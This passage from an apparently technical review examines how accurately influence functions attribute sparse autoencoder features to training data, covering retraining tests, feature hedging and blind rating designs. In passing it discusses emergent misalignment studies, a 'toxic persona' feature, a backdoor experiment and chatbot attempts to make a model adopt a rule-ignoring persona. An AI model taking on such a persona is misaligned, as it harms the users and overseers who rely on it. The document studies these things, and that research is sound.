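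The nine extra correct answers may have little to do with attribution. All 34 pairs removed after review were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 ordinary answers. A model trained on fewer refusals would probably refuse fewer harmless requests, regardless of which refusals were removed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one training seed, that the prompts used for selection and evaluation overlapped, and that they did not run a control with randomly removed pairs. Removing 34 refusals at random, with several seeds, would show how much of the gain depends on which refusals are removed.

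## How accurate are influence scores computed for a feature?

Almost every method described so far uses an influence function or a shortcut derived from one. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, that the change to the data is tiny and that we know the curvature exactly. None of this holds for a language model. Researchers have measured the resulting errors mainly when the query is a loss, and using a feature's activation as the query adds further errors.

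### Where the assumptions fail

Retraining a model from scratch can change a feature even when the data stay the same, but the influence formula only describes small movements around the solution the model already has. For example, suppose a model predicts $a + b$, and the training data only require the sum to be 3. Every pair with that sum fits equally well, so training from different starting weights could end at a different pair. The training loss would be the same, but a feature that depends only on $a$ could have a very different activation.

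Stopping training early causes a different problem. Suppose training on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 stopped at 2.5 instead of the best fit, 3. Removing the 2 and training until convergence gives 3.5. Half of that change of 1 would have happened from the extra training alone.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a NeurIPS paper, measured how much each failed assumption matters. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with retrained models. They divided the disagreement into five parts:

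| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the initial weights, not the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining also continues the unfinished training |
| Linearization error | The formula replaces a curve with a straight line |
| Solver error | The calculation only approximates the inverse curvature |

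The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in neural networks, and the non-convergence gap was the largest in a two-layer transformer. Linearization error was small for a single deleted example but rose sharply with the number of deleted examples.

### What the scores estimate instead

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, the formula approximates the solution to

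$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here, $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its current value. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two outputs. The last term is the damping. The solution, as a function of $\epsilon$, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Grosse and colleagues adopted as the target for large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a preprint, describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this modified problem.

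For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had rank correlations of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from the initial weights. With 20 deletions, these correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The estimates' correlations with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) were 0.52 to 0.99.

A feature's influence scores describe the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model. They help find examples the feature is sensitive to now, but not necessarily the documents that made the model develop the feature.

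### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), described in the preprint *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and predict the query's value for each subset by adding up the scores of the missing examples. They then retrain the model on each subset and measure the query's actual value. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

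Suppose a feature's activation is 2.0 and we remove two of the training examples A, B, C and D at a time:

| Removed | Predicted activation | Activation after retraining | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |

With $m$ subsets and rank differences $d_k$, the score is

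$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.8$$

The LDS doesn't depend on the size of the predicted changes. If every predicted change were ten times too large, the score would still be 0.8.

Random variation between training runs also limits the LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part due to this variation, which no method can predict. Suppose the standard deviation in a feature from changing the starting weights or data order is three times that from changing the subset. Even a perfect method's predictions would then correlate with single retraining runs at only about $1/\sqrt{1+9} = 0.32$. Averaging nine runs for each subset would raise this limit to 0.71. A low LDS can therefore mean that the influence scores are poor or that the researchers retrained too few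 times.

### The dispute over language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, a 2024 preprint by Li, Zhao and colleagues, gives a mostly negative answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tested whether the example with the most influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. With equal numbers of each, three gradient-based methods were right 92.5–95% of the time for Llama. With 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, the same methods were right at most 7.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A method that compares the examples' internal representations was right 97.7% of the time.

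This test assumes that the harmful examples are the influential ones, which is plausible but unmeasured. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and those selected by representation similarity worked better in two of three tasks. They did not test EK-FAC, so the results may not apply to several of the feature studies.

One of their explanations is less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data changed its parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmless data, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. They infer that changes in parameters don't reliably capture changes in behaviour. But an influence function multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the query, so two equally large changes can have very different scores.

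MAGIC, a method proposed by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids the assumptions about convergence and curvature by differentiating through the whole training run. It works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the query's value at the end of training. The only remaining approximation is the linear extrapolation from this small change to the removal of whole examples.

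The results were far better. With a random 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned with few trainable parameters. On Gemma, EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. The LDS fell as more data was removed.

These figures apply to one model, retrained with the same starting weights and data order. This suits SAE features fairly well, because an SAE is also specific to one model. But training must be smooth, meaning small changes in the data weights have steady effects, and standard training often isn't. A few hundred initial training steps can make it smooth enough, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

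Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Running one query for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take as much compute as about 50,000 to 80,000 training runs. The preprint *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries with limited compute.

EK-FAC may be good enough to sort data into broad groups without being accurate for one query, such as a feature's activation on one text. This could explain why it failed on Gemma, even though removing examples with high EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment in the experiments on bad career advice. Those experiments averaged over many answers and removed the most influential 20% of the data. The effect of a random 1% on one question is much smaller and harder to predict.

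**Pretraining.** *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026, preprint) studied small language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The method learns an adjustment to activations near the end of the model for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each adjustment imitates the effect of extra training on its subset. The method then looks for a small set of individual examples that would explain the pattern of effects. The comparison below used 256 subsets and 500 test texts.

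| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 0.08–0.10 |
| Text embeddings (GTE) | 0.10–0.13 |
| Influence functions with compressed gradients (LoGRA) | 0.11–0.13 |
| Learned similarity (AirRep; three smaller models) | 0.14–0.16 |
| STRIDE | 0.16–0.18 |

Even the best method is weak, and influence functions hardly do better than text embeddings, which don't use the trained model. The comparison with MAGIC isn't fair, because each subset kept only about 30% of the data, a much larger change than removing 1%. Random variation may also have lowered the scores.

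Other evidence for STRIDE is less clear. Dagli and colleagues took one gradient step on the highest-scoring examples and compared the change in log-probability with the change after a step on random examples. The differences were tiny, between −0.0125 and +0.0055, and ten of the twelve were negative. They interpret negative values as success, but under their formula a negative value means the selected examples helped less than random ones. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the result is evidence against the method.

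They also added 100 copies of some mathematics problems to a model's fine-tuning data. In one of these models, LoGRA gave large negative scores to the copies of 12 of the 45 problems, although training on a problem should help the model predict it. AirRep almost always found the copies, whether or not the model had memorized the problem. So finding a matching document, or one that activates a feature, isn't evidence that the document affected the model.

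All of these LDS results are for losses. The closest evidence for a direction in activation space comes from Kowal and colleagues, whose filtering experiments changed how evil or sycophantic a model's answers were. They measured the behaviour of the retrained models, not the activation that the scores predict.

### When the feature is off

Every training example gets a score of zero when the feature is off, as in the three-number example at the start. If the feature's activation is $\max(0, \theta - 4)$, adding two more 6s raises the mean $\theta$ from 3 to 4.2 and switches the feature on, with an activation of 0.2, but the scores predict no change. We can't calculate an LDS for these scores because the predictions are all the same and so can't be ranked.

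Using $\theta - 4$ as the query solves only part of the problem. Each extra 6 now has a predicted effect of +1, which is in the right direction. But two extra 6s are predicted to raise $\theta - 4$ from −1 to 1, when they really raise it to 0.2. The scores can show which examples push the feature towards switching on, but not reliably how many it would take.

In a TopK SAE, a feature with a large value before selection can still be off because $k$ others are larger. A training example can therefore turn the feature on by lowering other features' values, so the gap between the feature's value and the $k$-th largest would be a better query.

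Averaging a feature's activation over many random texts doesn't help much either. If the feature is active on one passage in 10,000, nearly the whole gradient comes from that passage.

Habibi and colleagues estimated how one gradient step changes each feature. They measured the change in the model's activations directly, but used the SAE's slopes to convert it into changes in features, and set the change to zero for every feature that was off before the step. If a fine-tuning pair switched on a new feature, their method would therefore show no change in that feature. Running the SAE on the new activations would have avoided this with little extra computation.

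### Influence that no feature receives

When the query is a prediction, we can calculate how much influence the SAE misses. Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation $x$ at one token. Since $x$ is the sum of the reconstruction and the remainder $e$, a training example's influence on the prediction through that token splits into

$$\sum_j (g^\top d_j)\,\mathcal{I}_{f_j}(z) \;+\; g^\top \mathcal{I}_e(z)$$

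where $\mathcal{I}_{f_j}(z)$ is the example's influence on feature $j$ and $\mathcal{I}_e(z)$ is its influence on each entry of the remainder. Changes to the layers after the SAE add a further term.

Suppose an example's influence on a two-dimensional activation is $(2, 1)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, so the total influence is their dot product, 3. The SAE has one active feature, with direction $(1, 0)$, and the example's influence on it is 1.5, which contributes 1.5 to the total. This leaves a remainder of $(0.5, 1)$, which contributes the other 1.5, so half of the total influence is not attributed to any feature.

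A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that this share is small. If an example pushes the activation along the direction of a feature that is off, the feature's activation doesn't change, so the whole push goes into the remainder.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, found that a linear function of the activation predicted about half of the remainder, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, and over 90% of the variation in its length. The remainder therefore isn't just random noise. Wider SAEs mostly reconstructed poorly in the same contexts as narrower ones. If a query involves one of these contexts, a wider SAE may not make the attribution much more complete.

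Some of the extra prediction loss that an SAE causes is easy to repair. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025, preprint) reduced it by 20–50% by training SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions, as well as its activations, for the last 25 million tokens of their training.

Reported figures can make an SAE's reconstruction error seem less important than it is. Gao and colleagues describe a common measure that compares the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations with its loss when those activations are set to zero. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE and 10 with zeros, the SAE "recovers" 97% of the loss. But setting a layer to zero can ruin a model, so almost any reasonable reconstruction looks good in comparison.

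### When the model changes but the SAE doesn't

Fine-tuning can change activations in ways that make a frozen SAE's features misleading. If it adds the same vector to every activation, and that vector's dot product with a feature's detector $w_j$ is 0.5, the feature's value before the threshold rises by 0.5 on every text, regardless of topic. If it instead rotates a concept's direction 60° away from a detector that used to match it, the detector's response to the concept halves, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. An influence function could predict both changes correctly, but explaining them by the feature's label would be wrong.

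The evidence on how much a mismatch between the SAE and the model matters is indirect. An SAE trained on Qwen's base model with chat text still reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction well, so much of an SAE's fit can survive fine-tuning. But most feature directions in Pythia turned sharply early in pretraining, so an SAE trained before that turn would have fit later checkpoints badly.

In the backdoor experiment by Kowal and colleagues, the features that led to the backdoor examples had directions that turned sharply. This suggests that an average could be misleading, because the features that reveal the most about fine-tuning may be the ones that an old SAE fits worst.

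Researchers can check for a mismatch by running the same texts through both versions of the model and comparing the size of the remainder, especially on texts that activate the chosen feature. They could also train the SAE briefly on the new activations, but this would change the detector, so the feature's activation would no longer be the same query in both versions.

### Validating the scores for one feature

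Fine-tuning is a good place to start, because retraining is feasible and the SAE's directions are more likely to keep their meaning. A researcher could choose one feature and a fixed set of held-out texts, including some where the feature is off. The query would be the feature's average value before the threshold is applied. Fine-tuning four times on each of 50 random subsets of the training data, for 200 runs in total, would give an LDS for that query. The variation between runs on the same subset would show how high the score could be. Four runs may not be enough, since Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used 12 for each filtered dataset in their study of bad advice.

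An LDS for random subsets doesn't directly test the top of the ranking, so the researcher should also retrain without the highest-scoring examples. As a control, the researcher should retrain without an equal number of random examples with similar lengths and losses, since removing long or difficult texts could disturb many features at once. Measuring some unrelated features in the same runs would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen one.

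If the experiment also requires retraining the SAE, the researcher should decide how to identify the feature in the new SAE before seeing the results. Requiring a single close match is risky, because SAEs trained with different seeds often lack one. The preprint *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports how well maps of the connections between features transfer from one seed to another, where a score of 1 means the transferred map reproduces the original perfectly. The average score was 0.246 when each feature was matched to one feature in the other SAE, and 0.568 when it could be matched to a combination of up to 32.

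Allowing a feature to match a combination of the new SAE's directions would keep some features from seeming to vanish when the SAE has only divided them differently. But a combination of 32 directions can also fit many meaningless directions, so the researcher should apply the same rule to random directions and to the runs with randomly removed data. If the feature fails to reappear in a third of those runs, its absence after removing the influential examples is weak evidence that those examples were responsible for it.

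## Do the examples that influence a feature share one concept?

Researchers already interpret features by naming what their top-activating examples have in common. Doing the same with the most influential documents can mislead, even when the influence scores are accurate, because a document's influence depends on more than whether it contains the feature's concept. The documents may all concern one concept when the feature is not monosemantic, or several concepts when it is.

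### Activation and influence can disagree

For simplicity, suppose a feature for legal language has activation $\theta h$ on a text, where $h$ measures the strength of the text's legal cues and $\theta$ is a weight in the language model, currently equal to 1. The model adds this activation to its score for the correct next word. If the model gives that word probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $-(1-p)h$. Counting the text more heavily in training therefore raises the feature's activation on other legal texts in proportion to $(1-p)h$.

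This example compares two invented documents, a standard software licence that the model has almost memorised and a novel in which a character reads out an unusual court order.

| Document | Activation | Probability of the correct next word | Influence, $(1-p)h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |
| Novel with a court order | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The licence activates the feature 20 times as strongly as the novel does, but the novel has 490 times as much influence on the feature because the model has almost nothing left to learn from the licence. In a real language model, even a text that doesn't activate the feature can influence it, because training on that text changes parameters that affect the feature's activation on other texts.

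*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds the same two factors in the last layer of a classifier. It writes the score for a test input with activation $x_t$ as a sum over the training examples,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i^\top x_t$$

An example contributes much only if its activation $x_i$ resembles the test input's and its weight $\alpha_i$ is large. In our example, $1-p$ corresponds to the weight. A search for top-activating examples doesn't use this weight. Even in the fellowship project, where the influential and top-activating documents had a high overlap of 0.468, about a third of each list was missing from the other.

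These scores describe only the finished model, so the model may still have learned the concept from the licence. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) avoids this problem by adding up each example's contributions throughout training. It also points out that the influential examples for a class needn't belong to that class, because an example of another class that the network misclassified can cause large corrections. For our legal feature, such an example might be a poem that the model mistook for a contract.

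### OpenAI's persona features

The best-known interpretation of a feature from top-activating texts comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts. They steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

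The strongest was feature 10, named "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The feature's activation separated all the misaligned models examined from the aligned ones. That activation rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

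Wang and colleagues interpreted the feature by reading the texts that activated it most. Among pretraining-style documents, these were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. Among chatbot conversations, they were often attempts to make the model adopt a persona that ignores its rules. But the pretraining-style documents came from WebText, an open dataset that differs from the one used to train the SAE, and the researchers didn't calculate any document's influence on GPT-4o.

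The steering results are good evidence that the direction already affected GPT-4o's behaviour before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, so the fine-tuning probably didn't create the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a preprint, supports this view by extracting a set of persona directions before fine-tuning any misaligned model. Neither result identifies the documents from which a model learned the persona. GPT-4o might have learned it from villains' dialogue, film reviews that describe villains, or arguments on internet forums. Wang and colleagues write only that the model "may learn a variety of personas" during pretraining.

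OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation fell the most in misaligned models. The post also examines the web documents that activate the feature. This feature's origin is even less clear, because OpenAI trained the model to be a helpful assistant after pretraining. Web documents that resemble an assistant's advice could activate the feature even if that later training did most to shape it.

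Arditi and Chen (2025), researchers outside OpenAI, used the same approach in their forum post *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. They interpreted each feature from the 20 texts that activated it most among 500,000 chatbot conversations and the 20 that activated it most among 500,000 documents in the Pile. Each group of 20 is 0.004% of the texts it was drawn from.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether training on top-activating documents changes a feature. For each of 23 features linked to misalignment, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web documents where the feature's average activation was highest. The feature's activation rose in 21 cases, and in eight of those the feature was among the 200 whose activation rose most. This suggests that documents chosen by activation often have influence in the expected direction. But they compared these documents with random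 ones only for their effect on misalignment, so some of the rises might have happened with any web text. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the documents contributed to the features during pretraining.

### Four combinations

A feature can be monosemantic or polysemantic, and its most influential examples can be coherent, meaning that they share a recognisable concept, or mixed. All four combinations are possible:

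| Feature | Influential examples | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | Coherent | A legal feature whose influential examples are contracts |
| Monosemantic | Mixed | A negation feature whose influential examples cover every subject, or include texts where the model wrongly expected a negation |
| Polysemantic | Coherent | A feature for legal language and bread recipes, when the model already predicts legal text almost perfectly and only recipes still have large gradients |
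| Polysemantic | Mixed | The same feature, when contracts and recipes both have large gradients |

Some of the examples for the negation feature can reasonably be called coherent, because they all contain negation. But a reader may not notice the negation in documents about football, medicine and tax, just as someone sorting by subject would see an odd mixture in the LaTeX and XML that helped induction heads form. Other examples are texts where the model wrongly expected a negation, and these don't contain the concept at all. If any relation between the members of a set is enough to make it coherent, almost every set will pass.

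The choice of query can also make a polysemantic feature look monosemantic. Suppose we calculate influence scores for the feature that responds to both legal language and bread recipes. We use its activation on a contract as one query, its activation on a recipe as another, and then take the average:

| Training documents | Influence on the contract query | Influence on the recipe query | Average |
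|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recipes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Food-safety regulations | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who reads only the top documents will find a coherent set of contracts, recipes or food-safety regulations, depending on the query. If the query is the average, the researcher might label the feature "food law", which describes neither of the things the feature responds to.

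So coherent influential examples are neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be monosemantic. This conclusion comes from definitions and invented cases, not a published finding, and it leaves open how often exceptions occur. Coherence could still be evidence of monosemanticity. If 80% of monosemantic features had coherent influential examples and only 40% of polysemantic ones did, finding a coherent set would double the odds that a feature was monosemantic. Nobody seems to have measured these rates.

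### How co-occurring concepts get merged

If two concepts often occur in the same texts, such as food-safety regulations, the data themselves might also cause an SAE to merge them into one feature.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show why an SAE can gain by doing this. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, but the SAE has only one feature. The first concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%, and the remaining inputs contain neither. The ideal feature would point at the first concept and ignore the second. But if we use the same unit vector as the feature's detector and direction, with no bias, we can calculate that a mixture has a lower error:

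| Feature's direction | Error when the first concept is alone | Error when both are present | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96 of the first, 0.29 of the second | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed feature reconstructs the first concept slightly worse when it occurs alone, but it reconstructs the combination much better. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. They also trained single-feature SAEs on synthetic data in which the first concept occurred in 25% of inputs, and changed how often the second occurred with it:

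| Relation between the concepts | Chance of the second concept, with / without the first | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | The first concept only |
| Second requires the first | 20% / 0% | The first, plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | The first, plus some of the second if the sparsity penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | The first, minus some of the second |

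With two features instead of one, the SAE separated the correlated concepts correctly. Hedging therefore comes from having too few features, whereas absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, so it is hard to choose a width that avoids both.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 new features to each and continued training. They compared each extended SAE with a copy that received the same further training without the new features. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should have lost that part. They measured how much of the change in the old features' decoder directions lay along the new features' directions, compared with random directions.

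The measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it stayed above zero even with 65,536 features. Random directions are a fairly weak comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned features tend to follow the directions with the most variation. Some of the excess may therefore not be due to hedging.

In a case that is easier to interpret, *Feature Hedging* describes how Chanin and colleagues added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature learned to respond to CSS files, which style web pages. The old feature whose component in the new feature's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to CSS files. Before the addition, the "rel" feature had apparently contained some of the CSS concept. The paper is a preprint, and a September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition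 in Neural Networks*, still lists it as not peer-reviewed.

A follow-up paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025; ICML 2026), shows that even a wide enough SAE can merge concepts if it uses too few features at a time. The experiment used data generated from 50 known directions, with about 11 active per input. An SAE that used 11 features per input recovered the directions exactly. One that used only five mixed correlated concepts in every feature, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the correct directions and the same limit. Training would therefore move an SAE away from the correct directions. Raising the number of active features during training didn't fully undo the mixing.

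For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs with around 200 active features per token did best at sparse probing. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for a number of active features at which decoder directions overlap little on average. In the synthetic data, this method gave the correct number, 11. They recommend treating it as one signal among several, since the overlap curve for Gemma was often too flat to identify a single best value.

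### Mixing in the model itself

The overlap between directions is also hard to interpret because the language model may already have mixed the concepts in the activations the SAE was trained on. In the synthetic data, all the true directions were perpendicular. In the preprint *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The networks often gave related words overlapping directions. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, for example, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other.

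Words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had to fit 10,000 words into 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues penalised large weights, as developers usually do when training language models. These networks didn't predict text, so we can't assume that a language model arranges words the same way. If it does, an SAE feature that responds to two related words may describe the model accurately. The documents that caused it to respond to both would then be in the language model's training data, whereas with hedging they would be in the text used to train the SAE.

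### Would the influential documents contain both concepts?

The applicant in the fellowship project hypothesized that if a feature responded to both legal and financial terms, its most influential documents would be ones where the two occur together, such as contracts and regulatory filings. The logbook also includes a proposal to use how often concepts co-occur to predict which ones an SAE will merge. The applicant moved on to feature splitting without testing either idea.

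The hedging example gives the hypothesis some support. At the best mixed direction, a document with both concepts turns the feature towards the second concept three times as strongly as a document with only the first turns it back. The two effects balance because documents with only the first concept are three times as common as documents with both. So if the query measures how much of the second concept the feature contains, the highest-scoring documents should contain both concepts.

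Not every kind of mixing should produce influential documents that contain both concepts. When two concepts are negatively correlated, the SAE subtracts some of the second from the feature for the first, because the second is rarer than usual when the first is present. The documents responsible should then contain the first concept without the second. Superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together, so a feature that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests might have two separate groups of influential documents and almost none that contain both. Counting the influential documents that contain both concepts could therefore help distinguish these causes, but only if the query covers both concepts fairly.

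### A blind test

There doesn't seem to be a published study in which people rate influential examples without knowing how the researchers selected them, and compare them with top-activating and random examples. Several studies come close:

- Kowal and colleagues grouped influential data into what they call "semantically coherent clusters", but they used SAE features to form the groups, so some coherence was guaranteed.
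- *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) trained an SAE on representations of a model's responses during reinforcement learning, then compared the features of responses with positive and negative influence. This describes the two groups without testing whether a reader could recognise them.
- Habibi and colleagues calculated the influence of training pairs, but a language model labelled their features from the six prompts that activated each one most distinctively.

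Blinding matters because a reader who expects a particular concept can easily find it. This risk is greater for interpretations like that of feature 1338, which relied on the words in a single training example.

A study could start with 30 features that seem monosemantic and 30 that seem polysemantic, based on held-out texts from the whole activation range. The researchers should choose these before calculating any influence scores. For each feature, they would collect four sets of passages of similar length:

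1. the most influential passages
2. the top-activating passages
3. passages chosen at random from those that activate the feature about as strongly as the influential ones
4. passages chosen at random from the whole corpus

The third set is important because influential passages might look coherent only because they activate the feature.

Raters would then see five passages at a time, four from one set and one from the corresponding set for a different feature, and try to pick the odd one out. They wouldn't see the feature's label, its activations or the type of set. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. With 20 trials for each of the 30 features in a group, the standard error at around 20% accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points for each type of set, or somewhat more if accuracy varies a lot between features. A second group of raters could describe what each set has in common and use the description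 to classify new passages. Descriptions vague enough to fit anything would score poorly on this test.

If raters did no better on the influential passages than on the third set, influence scores would add no coherence beyond what activation already provides. If they did equally well for monosemantic and polysemantic features, coherence wouldn't be a useful test of monosemanticity. Poor results on the influential passages would be harder to interpret, because inaccurate influence scores would also produce a mixed set. The researchers should therefore first check, by retraining, that removing the influential passages changes the feature more than removing the third set does.

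The same data could test the applicant's hypothesis. For each polysemantic feature with two known concepts, raters could count the passages that contain both. If 12 of 50 influential passages contained both, compared with 2 of 50 passages that activate the feature equally strongly, co-occurrence would be a plausible cause of the mixing. To test this directly, researchers could remove those 12 passages, retrain, and measure whether the feature still responds to both concepts.

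## Do feature-level attributions explain more than example-level ones?

A feature might explain the model's behaviour no better than a ranked list of examples does, even if blind raters found that the feature's influential examples share a concept. The feature could improve on the list in at least four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Possible advantage | Test |
|---|---|
| Shared wording misleads it less | Check whether the top-ranked examples contain the cause of the behaviour or only the same words |
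| It predicts the effect of retraining better | Retrain on the examples that each method selects and compare the behaviour |
| It describes the cause more briefly | Remove everything that fits the description, retrain and see how much of the behaviour remains |
| It finds causes nobody asked about | Plant a cause in the data and see whether an analyst who doesn't know about it can find it |

### The problem of shared wording

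A common complaint about example-level attribution is that it retrieves training texts that merely share words with the query. If so, a simple word search might do as well with much less computation. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested this in the peer-reviewed paper *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google language model, on sentences labelled with the facts each one states. They then picked facts that the model could recall only after fine-tuning and tried to find the sentences that state them.

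They compared three methods. BM25, a standard search formula, scores texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. TracIn takes the dot product of the query's and the training example's gradients at several points in training, without an inverse Hessian. The third method compares the model's activations on the two texts. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A method scores 100 if its top result is always correct and 50 if its first correct result always comes second.

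| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Gradients (TracIn) | 48.6 | 100 |
| Activations | 64.3 | 99.6 |

Word matching did better on real facts than the other two methods, despite those two only having to rank a shortlist that included every correct sentence. TracIn's score rose to 62.4 when Akyürek and colleagues used gradients from *before* fine-tuning, even though the model had not yet learned these facts. This suggests that the gradients partly measured how similar the texts were, rather than which sentences the model had learned the facts from.

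For the invented facts, Akyürek and colleagues paraphrased the relations and wrote each name in several forms, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so word matching lost much of its advantage. The model also couldn't have partly learned these facts in pretraining. It may already have been close to the answer on real facts, which would leave little gradient for TracIn to detect.

The experiment tests whether a method finds sentences that state a fact, which aren't necessarily the sentences that taught the model that fact. Later work found weaknesses in both BM25 and TracIn. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply on paraphrased queries. TracIn also missed supporting examples whose questions had a different form, and tended to retrieve sentences with the same missing word as the query.

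### A test with filtered training data

A more direct test is to train a model without the supposed cause. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in the preprint *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

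Each correct test sentence came with a wrong version that differed as little as possible, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one.

| What the model had to learn | Top ten with the property, best influence method | Word matching |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | Worse |
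| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" need a negation | up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

So influence methods often beat word matching here, but not always. Word matching's perfect score for "himself" is unsurprising because the two versions differ only in that word, and searching for it finds sentences that contain it. The comparison on facts is unfair to word matching for a similar reason. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one score from the other removes "Paris" from the search. Word matching did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues used the correct version alone.

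Sentences without the property may still have helped the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help it learn to match "himself" to "boy". With K-FAC, the most consistent method overall, most of the influential sentences that lacked the grammatical property contained something related to it. For facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

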